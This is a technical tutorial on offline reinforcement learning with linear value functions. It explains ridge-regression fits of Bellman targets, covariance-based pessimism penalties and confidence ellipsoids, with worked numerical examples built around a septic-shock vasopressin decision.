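# Ridge regression and covariance-based uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning with linear value functions

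## Learning from logged transitions with a linear model

Offline reinforcement learning learns a decision policy from a fixed log of past interaction, without collecting new data. One of the best-understood methods assumes that long-run values are linear in a set of known features. It estimates those values by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and then lowers each estimate more where the log contains fewer similar cases. Both steps use the covariance matrix, which is a sum over the logged features.

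Learning from a log is most attractive where the environment consists of people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, mention clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education. Logs accumulate from ordinary operation, whereas accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build. An algorithm that learns by experimenting on people also makes many of its bad decisions early.

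Treatment records for septic shock, dangerously low blood pressure caused by infection, are a good example. Clinicians raise the pressure with one drug, norepinephrine, and must decide whether and when to add a second, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to find a rule for that decision, in a study of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The training log came from existing health records of 3,608 patients treated at five Californian hospitals between 2012 and 2023, according to a 2025 summary of the same title from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM).

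### The decision process

We can model such a case by dividing the first day of treatment into six four-hour periods. At the start of each period, the patient's recorded *state* s consists of blood pressure, lactate level, and current norepinephrine dose. The clinician takes an *action* a, either starting vasopressin or waiting. The period then yields a *reward* between 0 and 1 (say 1 if blood pressure stays in its target range and 0 otherwise), and the patient moves to a next state s′. A process like this with a fixed number of steps H is a finite-horizon Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state, Pₕ(s′ | s,a), depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. These probabilities may change from one step h to the next.

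A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state at each step. Its *value* Vₕ(s) is the total reward it collects on average from step h to the end, starting in state s. The *Q-value* Qₕ(s,a) is the same average when the first action is a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and the policy takes over afterwards. The Bellman equation connects the two:

Qₕ(s,a) = E[ rₕ + Vₕ₊₁(s′) | s, a ]

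Vₕ(s) is the average of Qₕ(s,a) over the actions the policy picks in s, and the value after the last step is zero. For the best policy, the average becomes a maximum, V⋆ₕ(s) = maxₐ Q⋆ₕ(s,a). Anyone who knew the transition probabilities and rewards could therefore solve the problem backwards, from step H to step 1.

The second term can make the action with the lower immediate reward the better one. In an invented example, waiting at step 5 earns an expected reward of 0.7 and starting vasopressin earns 0.6, but the patient is stable for the last period with probability 0.7 after starting the drug and 0.4 after waiting. If a stable patient is worth 0.9 at step 6 and an unstable one 0.4, starting the drug is worth 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 1.35, while waiting is worth 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 1.30.

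Since each reward lies between 0 and 1, a value at step h lies between 0 and H − h + 1. The measure of success is *suboptimality*, the difference at step 1 between the value of the best policy and the value of the learned policy.

### What the log must satisfy

The log holds K trajectories, for instance one for each of K patients. Each step of a trajectory gives one *logged transition*, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The rule that chose the actions is the *behaviour policy*. As Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial*, some theory assumes cleaner data, in which state-action pairs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and need not form trajectories. Hospital records are instead whole trajectories generated by a behaviour policy, which changes as clinicians learn.

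Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, ask for only one condition on the log, which they call *compliance*. Take the transition that trajectory τ logged at step h, and call its state and action s and a. Compliance requires that

Pr( reward, next state | s and a, and everything logged at step h in trajectories 1 to τ − 1 ) = Pr( rₕ, sₕ₊₁ | s, a ),

where the right-hand side belongs to the true process. Once the state and action are fixed, in other words, earlier records have no further bearing on the outcome, and the outcome follows the real probabilities. The condition leaves the choice of actions free. A clinician may change practice after each patient, and the proofs would survive even an adversary picking the treatments.

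Compliance can fail unnoticed when the log omits something that influenced both the treatment and the result. For example, if clinicians hold back vasopressin from patients who look grey, and nobody records how patients look, then outcomes in the log depend on more than the logged state and action. Compliance also doesn't guarantee coverage. A log in which no patient received vasopressin can be compliant and still be useless for judging the drug.

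### Linear MDPs

With many possible states, most appear in the log once or never, so the learner has to carry information from one state to another. The carrier is a *feature map* φ(s,a), a known function that turns each state and action into a vector of d numbers. The assumption that makes it work dates in its current form from two papers of 2019: Yang and Wang (2019), in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. (The lead author is Chi Jin; Ying Jin led the 2020 paper on pessimism.) A process is a *linear MDP* if at every step

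Pₕ(s′ | s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ μₕ(s′)  and  E[ rₕ | s,a ] = φ(s,a)ᵀ θₕ.

The learner knows φ but not θₕ, a vector of d numbers, or μₕ, which assigns d numbers, possibly negative, to each next state. The usual normalisation is ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≤ 1, ‖θₕ‖ ≤ √d and ‖μₕ(S)‖ ≤ √d, where S is the set of all states. The bound on μₕ is used to guarantee that a sum of the vectors μₕ(s′), with weights between 0 and H, has norm at most H√d.

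Now take any function V that assigns each state a number between 0 and H, and compute its *Bellman backup*, the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state:

E[ rₕ + V(s′) | s,a ] = φ(s,a)ᵀθₕ + Σ φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(s′) V(s′) = φ(s,a)ᵀ( θₕ + Σ V(s′) μₕ(s′) ),

with the sums running over next states s′. The bracket does not contain s or a. Call it w, and the backup is exactly φ(s,a)ᵀw, with ‖w‖ ≤ √d + H√d ≤ 2H√d. In particular the Q-values of every policy are linear in φ. But the identity covers *any* V, including a badly wrong one, and the method depends on that. When it fits step h by regression, the number it regresses on (the *Bellman target*) is the observed reward plus an estimated value of the next state. However poor that estimate is, a linear function describes the average target without error.

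The unknown μₕ has d entries for each state, and there may be infinitely many states. The learner needs only the d numbers in w for each step, so it never has to recover μₕ.

In one easily interpreted version of the linear MDP, φ(s,a) gives the mixing proportions over d prototype situations, each with its own reward and distribution of next states. Suppose there are two prototypes, the first with expected reward 0.9 and expected next value 2, and the second with expected reward 0.2 and expected next value 1. Adding reward and next value for each prototype gives w = (2.9, 1.2). A patient whose situation is 80 per cent the first prototype and 20 per cent the second then has a backup of 0.8 × 2.9 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 2.56.

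*Tabular* problems, which have finitely many states and actions and a separate entry for each pair, are a special case of the linear model. Let d be the number of state–action pairs, and let φ(s,a) be the vector with a 1 in that pair's position and zeros elsewhere. The entries of θₕ are then the expected rewards, the entries of μₕ(s′) are the transition probabilities into s′, and w is the table of backups. These features require no further assumptions, but d is very large and nothing generalises from one pair to another.

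Linearity is a strong assumption. According to Che, linear MDPs satisfy two weaker conditions at once, that every policy's Q-values are linear and that backups of linear Q-functions stay linear. The assumption also restricts the features. Next-state probabilities must add up to 1, so φ(s,a)ᵀμₕ(S) = 1 for every state-action pair, which confines all the feature vectors to a single hyperplane.

Jin and colleagues argued in their 2019 paper that the linear transition model is nearly necessary if backups are to stay linear for every policy. Their argument assumes finitely many states and, in each state, two actions with different features. For any state x and two such actions, some linear Q-function differs by exactly 1 between them. Suppose two policies agree everywhere except in x, where each picks a different one of the two actions. Subtracting one policy's backup of this Q-function from the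 other's leaves Pₕ(x | s,a), the probability of landing in x. If both backups are linear in φ, this probability is too. Yang and Wang reached a matching equivalence for the backup that takes the best next action. The assumption can be weakened by requiring linearity only for the value functions that the algorithm can produce, which is all that the regret proof in the 2019 paper uses.

### Why acting on plain estimates misleads

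Linearity makes the estimates possible, but it doesn't make them safe to act on. The problem already appears in a multi-armed bandit, which has a single state and a single step. Suppose a log covers 51 actions. One has a true mean reward of 0.5 and 100 observations. The other 50 each have a true mean reward of 0 and one observation. Every observation has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple but lets rewards fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

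The estimate for the good action is 0.5, give or take 0.1. The other 50 estimates are pure noise, and the largest of them averages about 2.25. A *greedy* learner, which picks the action with the highest estimate, chooses correctly in fewer than one log in a million. All 51 estimates are unbiased, but taking the maximum introduces bias because it favors estimates that are too high by chance, and the actions with the fewest observations have the noisiest estimates. Jin and colleagues (2020) call this *spurious correlation* because the learned policy and the errors in the estimates depend on the same data. It is one of three terms in their decomposition of suboptimality.

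A longer log may not help a greedy learner. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions whose true means are 1 and 0, where the log contains the better action N − 1 times and the worse one once. The greedy learner's expected loss is at least 0.075 for every N ≥ 2, because all the extra data comes from the better action and the worse action's mean is still estimated from one sample.

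The remedy is to subtract from each estimate a penalty that shrinks as the number of observations n grows, such as 3/√n. In the example with 51 actions, this penalty is 0.3 for the good action, which lowers its estimate to about 0.2. The penalty is 3 for each of the others, and the highest of their estimates now averages −0.75. A bad action is chosen only if the noise in its single observation exceeds roughly 3.2, and the chance that this happens for any of the 50 is between 3 and 4 per cent. Other multipliers are possible. Chen and colleagues use the penalty √(2 log(4A/δ)/n) for A actions and an allowed failure probability δ. With δ = 0.05, this is about 4.08/√n, and the chance of choosing a bad action falls below one in a thousand.

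This approach, called *pessimism*, chooses actions by a lower confidence bound on their value instead of by the estimate. It can miss good actions that appear rarely in the log. If one of the thinly observed actions had a true mean of 2, four times that of the well-observed one, the 3/√n rule would have passed over it in nearly nine out of ten logs. Online learners do the reverse and inflate uncertain estimates, because trying an overestimated action corrects the estimate. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nothing corrects an overestimate offline, so optimism leads to confident choices that fail on deployment.

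With several steps, overestimates spread backward because the maximum over actions at one step enters the Bellman target of the step before. If a state's true value is 0.5 but its estimate is 2.25, the error inflates the estimated value of every earlier action that leads to it.

In a large state space, counting observations no longer works, so the covariance matrix replaces the count. The two agree when each state–action pair has its own feature, as in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026). The matrix is then diagonal, each entry is a pair's visit count n plus the ridge parameter λ, and the penalty becomes a multiple of 1/√(n + λ).

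### Where the ingredients came from

The confidence bound comes from linear bandits, which are linear MDPs with H = 1. Auer (2002) and Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), among others, showed how to regress rewards on features and add a bonus for feature directions with little data. The backward chain of regressions is least-squares value iteration, which builds on Bradtke and Barto's linear least-squares methods (1996).

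Applying bandit algorithms naively to problems with H steps gives regret that grows exponentially in H. In February 2019, Yang and Wang showed that the number of samples needed can scale with the number of features rather than the number of states, provided the learner can query a simulator at any state and action. Later that year, Jin and colleagues removed the need for a simulator by adding the bandit bonus to least-squares value iteration, and kept the regret polynomial in H. "Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?" (2020) uses the same bonus but subtracts it instead of adding it.

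## Fitting the value weights by ridge regression

At step h, the backward recursion has already computed V̂ₕ₊₁, an estimate of each state's value at the next step. The backup of V̂ₕ₊₁ equals φ(s,a)ᵀw for some unknown vector w, so each step reduces to estimating the d entries of w from K logged transitions.

### The objective and its solution

Fix a step h and drop it from the notation. Trajectory i supplies a feature vector φᵢ, a reward rᵢ and a next state s′ᵢ, and these give the Bellman target yᵢ = rᵢ + V̂(s′ᵢ). At step H nothing follows, so the target is just the reward. The ridge weights ŵ are the vector u that minimises

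Σᵢ (yᵢ − φᵢᵀu)² + λ‖u‖²,

where λ is a positive number that the analyst picks. The first term measures misfit and the second discourages long vectors. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

−2 Σᵢ φᵢ(yᵢ − φᵢᵀu) + 2λu = 0.

Collecting the terms in u gives the *normal equations*,

(Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI) u = Σᵢ φᵢyᵢ.

The bracket is the covariance matrix Λ. For any nonzero vector v, vᵀΛv = Σᵢ(φᵢᵀv)² + λ‖v‖² is positive, so Λ has an inverse and the objective has exactly one minimiser:

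ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢ( rᵢ + V̂(s′ᵢ) ).

Take the earlier example with two prototype situations, where the true weights are w = (2.9, 1.2), and suppose the log holds four transitions.

| Transition | φ | Reward | V̂(next state) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

With λ = 1, Λ has rows (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and its inverse has rows (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.7). The sum of φᵢyᵢ is (8, 2), so ŵ = (2.2, 0.6). Both weights are too low. Ordinary least squares, which is the same calculation with λ = 0, gives (3.0, 1.0). λ has a strong effect here because there are only four transitions.

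### Why one next state per transition is enough

The backup is an average over all possible next states, but the log records only one of them for each transition. Suppose for now that V̂ is a fixed function, chosen without looking at the log. Under compliance, the target then satisfies

E[ yᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ ] = φᵢᵀw.

A single target can be far off. If a patient is equally likely to reach a state worth 0 or a state worth 2, no target equals the true average of 1. But the errors have mean zero, and regression is designed to average them out across transitions with related features.

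This works because V̂ stays put while the regression varies u. Suppose instead that one function f appeared on both sides, as the prediction at (s,a) and as the source of the next-state value V_f(s′). The expected squared error at a given state and action would then be

( E[ r + V_f(s′) ] − f(s,a) )² + Var( r + V_f(s′) ).

We want to minimise only the first term. The second also depends on f, so minimising the sum would favour functions whose next-state values vary little, even if those functions are wrong. To remove the second term, the learner would need two independent next states from the same state and action, but a patient goes through each four-hour period only once.

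*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids the problem by moving the next-state expectation out of the regression function and into the target. *On Instrumental Variable Regression for Deep Offline Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes how the method holds the previous Q-function fixed in each round of regression, and notes that deep Q-networks do the same with a frozen copy of the network. With V̂ fixed, the variance term is constant and doesn't affect the minimiser. In a finite-horizon problem, V̂ is fixed automatically, because the value function for step h+1 is computed before the fit for step h begins.

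The backup of any function is linear, even when the function contains a maximum over actions, a penalty and a truncation, as V̂ does. Each step is therefore still a correctly specified regression, as Brantley and Kakade note in their lecture slides *Linear MDPs*.

The assumption that V̂ is fixed is false in practice. The next state s′ᵢ is also the starting state in trajectory i's record for step h+1, so the algorithm has already used it to fit V̂. The targets and noise are therefore related, so the confidence radius has to be larger.

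### The model that the fit implies

The regression estimates only w, the weights of one backed-up function. Yet we can split ŵ into two parts that look like estimates of the unknowns in the linear MDP:

θ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢrᵢ  and  μ̂(s′) = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢ · 1{s′ᵢ = s′}.

The first is a ridge estimate of the reward vector θ. The second is a ridge estimate of the transition measures μ, which puts a point mass on each next state in the log and nothing anywhere else. Plugging both into the Bellman equation gives

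θ̂ + Σ V̂(s′) μ̂(s′) = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢrᵢ + Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢV̂(s′ᵢ) = ŵ,

where the first sum runs over next states s′. So an analyst who builds this model and plans with it gets the same weights as one who never thinks about a model. In the example, θ̂ = (0.7, 0.1) and the next-value part is (1.5, 0.5), which add up to (2.2, 0.6).

Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, prove this equivalence for the problem of estimating the value of one given policy. There the calculation becomes very compact. Let φ^π(s′) be the average feature vector over the actions that the policy π takes in s′. The next-step value is then φ^π(s′)ᵀŵₕ₊₁, which is linear in the next step's weights, and the recursion is

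ŵₕ = θ̂ + M̂ ŵₕ₊₁,  with  M̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢ φ^π(s′ᵢ)ᵀ.

If the dynamics are the same at every step, a single d × d matrix M̂ is enough for the whole horizon. The value estimate is also a weighted average of the logged rewards, which makes it a form of importance sampling, a technique that reweights logged outcomes to imitate a different policy. *Optimal Estimation of Off-Policy Policy Gradient via Double Fitted Iteration* (2022) extends the equivalence between the regression and model-based estimators to the gradient of a policy's value with respect to its parameters. The model-based gradient estimator is intractable to implement, but the regression gives the same estimate.

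Policy learning can't use the same shortcut. The maximum over actions and the penalty make V̂ nonlinear in the next step's weights, so the recursion can't be reduced to multiplication by a fixed matrix, and the algorithm must re-evaluate V̂ at each of the K logged next states.

The implied transition model may not be a probability distribution. For a new state and action with features φ, it gives logged next state s′ᵢ the weight φᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ. For a patient entirely in the second prototype, φ = (0, 1), the weights on the four next states in the example are −0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, which sum to 0.4. A set of weighted point masses is a probability distribution only if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, as *Modeling transition dynamics in MDPs with RKHS embeddings of conditional distributions* (2011) states for similar models built with kernels. The estimate μ̂ can have negative entries even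 when the assumed model does not allow them, as in the linear MDP that Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) define with unsigned measures in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*.

Fitted values can therefore fall outside the possible range. If transitions 3 and 4 had both had targets of 0, the fitted value of the second prototype would have been −0.6, although rewards are never negative. Truncating the estimates to the interval from 0 to H − h + 1 corrects this.

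The implied distribution also doesn't approach the true one as the log grows. If lactate is a continuous measurement, for example, the true distribution gives probability zero to any exact value, while μ̂ always puts all its mass on the exact values in the log. In their 2019 paper, Jin and colleagues note that no algorithm can guarantee, from finitely many samples, closeness in *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Their proof requires only that the averages of value functions under the implied model be close to the true averages, for the small class of value functions that the algorithm can produce. They call their method "model-free" in this sense. By the equivalence above, the model-based and model-free calculations are the same, so the label describes what the analysis requires to be accurate.

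### What λ does

The first purpose of λ is to make the fit well defined. Suppose one coordinate of φ is 1 when the clinician starts vasopressin and 0 otherwise, and no patient in the log received the drug. That coordinate is zero in every φᵢ, so Σᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ has a row of zeros and no inverse, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the data equally well. Theorists often rule this case out by assumption. Yin and colleagues, for instance, assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ under the behaviour policy is positive, so that every direction appears in the data. The formula for ŵ does not need this assumption when λ > 0.

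Let v be a direction with φᵢᵀv = 0 for every i. Multiplying the normal equations by vᵀ leaves λvᵀŵ = 0, so ŵ has no component along v for any λ > 0. In the vasopressin example, the drug's coordinate gets weight zero. If the other features are the same for both actions, the fit then predicts the same value for starting the drug as for waiting. We can't tell from ŵ that this prediction has no data behind it, but we can from Λ, which the next section uses to measure uncertainty.

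The second effect of λ is *shrinkage*, which pulls the estimate towards zero. Keep V̂ fixed and write each target as yᵢ = φᵢᵀw + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the noise. Since Σᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ = Λ − λI,

ŵ = Λ⁻¹(Λ − λI)w + Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢεᵢ = w − λΛ⁻¹w + Λ⁻¹ Σᵢ φᵢεᵢ.

Given the logged features, the last term averages to zero if the trajectories are independent. The *conditional bias* of the ridge weights is therefore

E[ ŵ | features ] − w = −λΛ⁻¹w.

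If clinicians change their practice in response to earlier patients' results, the decomposition still holds, but the noise term is no longer guaranteed to average to zero, because later patients' features can depend on the noise in earlier patients' results. Each εᵢ still has mean zero given everything logged before it at that step, and the confidence bound relies on this weaker property.

The tabular case, where Λ is diagonal, shows the bias most simply. A state–action pair with n visits gets the estimate

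(sum of its n targets) / (n + λ).

For a state-action pair visited n times, the expected estimate is n/(n + λ) times the true backup, so the bias is −λ/(n + λ) times the true backup. With λ = 1 and a true backup of 2.56, the estimate averages 1.28 after one visit, 2.05 after four and 2.53 after a hundred. A pair that never appears in the data gets an estimate of 0. The ridge penalty has the same effect as adding λ imaginary visits with target 0. With general features, it is equivalent to adding d imaginary transitions with target 0, one for each coordinate, whose features are √λ in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere.

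The formula also explains the missing probability in the four-transition example. The total weight that the implied model gives to the next states is its prediction for a function that is 1 everywhere, with no reward. The true weight vector for that function is μ(S), which is (1, 1) here, and there is no noise, so the total is 1 − λφᵀΛ⁻¹(1, 1), or 0.4 for the second prototype. As λ goes to zero, the total approaches 1, but the four weights approach −0.5, −0.5, 1 and 1. The first two are negative because the log has no pure case of the second prototype, so the fit has to extrapolate by subtracting the first prototype from the mixtures.

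Those larger weights also amplify noise. If each target has noise variance σ², the estimate for the second prototype has variance 2.5σ² under ordinary least squares and 0.2σ² under ridge regression with λ = 1. Ridge also introduces a bias of −0.55 on a true value of 1.2, so its mean squared error for that prototype is lower only when σ is above about 0.36.

Shrinkage lowers every estimate in the tabular case, but in general it can raise some of them, so it doesn't reliably provide pessimism. With the same four feature vectors but true weights of (2.9, 0.2), the bias is −0.85 for the first prototype and +0.15 for the second, so the ridge estimate for the poorly covered prototype is too high on average. Shrinkage pulls the vector ŵ towards zero, and the inverse matrix mixes the coordinates, so a single prediction can move either way. To get a lower bound, a learner has to subtract a separate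 penalty large enough to cover this bias as well as the noise.

Jin and colleagues (2020) use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the bias at features φ is at most H√(dλ) times √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which also scales the penalty. They set λ = 1. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, this gives the imaginary data about the weight of one real transition in each direction. A much smaller λ would reduce the bias but allow very long weight vectors, since the general bound on the length of ŵ is H√(Kd/λ). The proof of the confidence radius uses this bound.

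The same paper gives a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the weights have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance I/λ, and the targets have Gaussian noise with variance 1. The posterior is then Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance Λ⁻¹. (The paper prints the prior covariance as λI, which is the same at the value it uses, λ = 1.) Real targets fit these assumptions poorly, because they lie in a bounded interval and their variance can differ between states. The Bayesian interpretation therefore helps explain the formula, but the guarantee needs a separate argument.

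### Computational cost

For each step, forming Λ takes about Kd² multiplications and solving the normal equations takes on the order of d³, regardless of the number of states. Computing the targets usually takes more. Before fitting step h, the algorithm must evaluate V̂ₕ₊₁ at all K logged next states, comparing |A| actions at each. The penalty for each action includes φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, which takes d² multiplications, so the total is about K|A|d². Without the penalty, it would be K|A|d.

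The septic-shock training log has 3,608 patients, with 50 features, two actions and six steps. At each step, forming the matrix takes about 9 million multiplications, solving the system about 0.1 million, and evaluating the next states about 18 million. The whole recursion takes roughly 145 million, which an ordinary laptop finishes in well under a second. The finished policy doesn't need the log, only ŵ and Λ⁻¹ for each step, about 15,000 numbers in total.

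If d is larger than K, solving for the prediction takes less computation with the K × K matrix G, whose entries are the inner products φᵢᵀφⱼ. The prediction is then k(φ)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹y, where k(φ) lists the inner products of φ with the logged features. This equals φᵀŵ exactly, and the time to solve the system grows with K³ instead of d³. Jin and colleagues used this form in 2020 to extend the method to kernels, where d may be infinite.

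When new records arrive, there is no need to invert Λ from scratch. One more transition with features φ adds φφᵀ to Λ, and the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse directly:

(Λ + φφᵀ)⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹ − (Λ⁻¹φ)(Λ⁻¹φ)ᵀ / (1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

This takes on the order of d² multiplications instead of d³. The 2019 online algorithm relies on this method because it refits the weights for every step after every episode. Maximising over actions at the stored next states still dominates the algorithm's runtime, which is of order K²H|A|d² over K episodes, compared with KH|A|d² for a single offline pass.

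When a hospital adds patients to its log, it also avoids only part of the computation. A rank-one update revises Λ⁻¹ quickly, but a new record changes V̂ₕ₊₁ and therefore the targets of all the old transitions at step h, so an exact refit has to recompute every target.

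## The covariance matrix as a measure of uncertainty

Unlike the ridge weights, the covariance matrix Λ = Σᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ + λI measures how much data lies in each direction of feature space. This determines how far off the prediction for any state and action could be.

### Directions and eigenvalues

Let q be a vector of length 1, which stands for a direction. Then

qᵀΛq = Σᵢ (φᵢᵀq)² + λ.

For a unit vector q, a logged transition whose features have length 1 and point along q adds 1 to qᵀΛq. If the features are at 45 degrees to q, the transition adds one half, and if they are at right angles, it adds nothing. Since Λ is symmetric, it has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and if q is one of them, qᵀΛq is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is therefore λ plus the amount of data along its eigenvector.

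In the log of four transitions from the previous section, Λ has rows (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Its eigenvalues are about 3.62 in the direction (0.97, 0.23) and 1.38 in the direction (−0.23, 0.97). Subtracting λ = 1 from each leaves 2.62 and 0.38, which add up to 3, the sum of the squared lengths of the four feature vectors. Most of the data therefore lies close to the first prototype.

Λ is only loosely a covariance matrix, because its formula doesn't subtract the mean or divide by the number of records. In slides for a talk on the 2020 paper, Ying Jin calls it the "augmented sample covariance matrix", where "augmented" refers to the added λI. Keeping the mean suits a model without an intercept, which always predicts 0 at φ = 0. Without the division, ten times as much data makes the eigenvalues roughly ten times as large.

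### From a region of weights to an error bar

The ridge objective is quadratic and has its minimum at ŵ, so moving from ŵ to another weight vector w raises it by exactly (w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ). The *confidence ellipsoid* contains all the weight vectors for which this increase is small:

(w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ) ≤ β².

Here β is the confidence radius. The next section works out how large β must be for the ellipsoid to contain the true weights with a stated probability. Boyd and Lall explain in *Ellipsoids* that the axes of any region of this form point along the eigenvectors, with half-lengths proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalues. The ellipsoid is therefore short in directions with plenty of data and long in directions with little data. In the example, the half-lengths are 0.53β and 0.85β.

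The ellipsoid in this form comes from *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011). The paper allows the features to arrive in any sequence, including one chosen in response to earlier results. Compliance gives clinicians the same freedom. The paper's online algorithm searches the ellipsoid for the weight vector and action with the highest predicted reward, whereas an offline learner is interested in the lowest.

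Policy learning needs a bound on the error of a single prediction φᵀŵ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality provides one. Insert Λ^(1/2) and its inverse between the two vectors:

|φᵀ(w − ŵ)| = |(Λ^(−1/2)φ)ᵀ(Λ^(1/2)(w − ŵ))| ≤ √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) · √((w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ)).

Inside the ellipsoid, the last factor is at most β. The other factor, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), is the *width* of φ, so the error is at most β times the width. No smaller bound holds throughout the ellipsoid, because the weight vector ŵ + βΛ⁻¹φ/√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) lies on its boundary and has exactly this error.

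If the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, the error bars hold simultaneously for all states and actions, including those absent from the log. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the converse also holds. If the error bars hold for every vector φ, the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, because the largest ratio of error to width over all nonzero φ equals √((w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ)). The bandit penalty in the first section contained the number of actions A because it had to cover each action's estimate separately. The ellipsoid covers all actions at once, even if there are infinitely many, so β depends on the dimension d instead of A.

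The table shows the error bars for the four-transition log with an illustrative β of 2. The true weights are (2.9, 1.2) and ŵ is (2.2, 0.6), so √((w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ)) ≈ 1.64. Since this is below 2, every interval must contain the true backup.

| φ | Estimate | Width | Estimate ± 2 × width | True backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.20 | 0.55 | 1.10 to 3.30 | 2.90 |
| (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.84 | −1.07 to 2.27 | 1.20 |
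| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.40 | 0.45 | 0.51 to 2.29 | 2.05 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.88 | 0.43 | 1.01 to 2.75 | 2.56 |

The second prototype never occurs by itself in the log, and it has the widest interval. For the equal mixture, the ellipsoid gives an error bar of 0.89, much smaller than 1.38, the average of the two prototypes' error bars (1.10 and 1.67). Two of the logged patients were equal mixtures, and their results constrain the sum of the two weights more tightly than either weight alone. The negative off-diagonal entry of Λ⁻¹ reflects this.

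### An effective number of observations

In the tabular case, the width is 1/√(n + λ) for a state–action pair with n visits, which suggests reading

m = 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

as a number of observations for general features too. In their 2019 paper, Jin and colleagues call m the effective number of samples along φ. The error bar is then β/√m, which has the same form as the error bar for a simple average.

In the example, m is 3.33 for the first prototype. Two pure cases contribute 2 and λ contributes 1, which is the total a table would give. The two mixed patients add the remaining 0.33. For the second prototype, m is 1.43, of which λ contributes 1 and the mixed patients most of the rest. Deleting the first prototype's two pure cases would lower m for the second to 1.33. Those cases provide no direct information about the second prototype, but they help determine how much of a mixed patient's result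 to attribute to the first.

However, m is not a literal count of transitions. The equal mixture has m = 5 in a log of only four transitions because its feature vector is short. The vector's squared length is 0.5, so m would be λ/‖φ‖² = 2 even if the log were empty. Short vectors produce small predictions, so the possible errors are also smaller.

The effective count m also stays low for a drug that no patient received. Suppose the vasopressin coordinate is 0.7 when the clinician starts the drug and 0 otherwise, which leaves room for the other features in a vector of length at most 1. If every logged patient waited, the only nonzero entry in that coordinate's row of Λ is the λ on the diagonal, and the squared width for starting the drug is at least 0.49/λ. With λ = 1, m is therefore at most 2.04 for starting the drug. A million more patients who waited would not change this limit, although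 they would narrow the error bar for waiting.

The coverage assumption of Yin and colleagues rules out this situation. If κ is the smallest eigenvalue they assume to be positive, then with many independent trajectories every eigenvalue of Λ is at least about κK, and no width is much larger than 1/√(κK). In a tabular problem, the assumption requires the behaviour policy to reach every state–action pair with positive probability.

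### Why widths are small on the log

Away from the log, widths can stay large forever. On the log itself they can't, at least on average, because the squared widths of the logged features have a fixed budget. Jin and colleagues prove this by rewriting the sum as a trace. Let ℓ₁, …, ℓ_d be the eigenvalues of Σᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ, which are those of Λ minus λ. Then

Σᵢ φᵢᵀΛ⁻¹φᵢ = tr( Λ⁻¹ Σᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ ) = Σⱼ ℓⱼ/(ℓⱼ + λ) ≤ d.

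Each direction contributes less than 1 to the sum of squared widths, however much data it has. In the tabular case, n visits to the same state-action pair contribute 1/(n + λ) each, or n/(n + λ) together. The four transitions in the example have squared widths of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 1, half the limit of d = 2.

For the septic-shock log, with 3,608 patients and 50 features, the squared widths at each step average at most 50/3,608, or about 0.014, so the average width is at most 0.12. At most 200 patients can have a width of 0.5 or above, because each contributes at least 0.25 to a sum of squared widths that cannot exceed 50. A unit vector in a direction missing from the log has width 1 when λ = 1. Wide error bars therefore occur for decisions unlike those in the log, or for the few unusual records within it.

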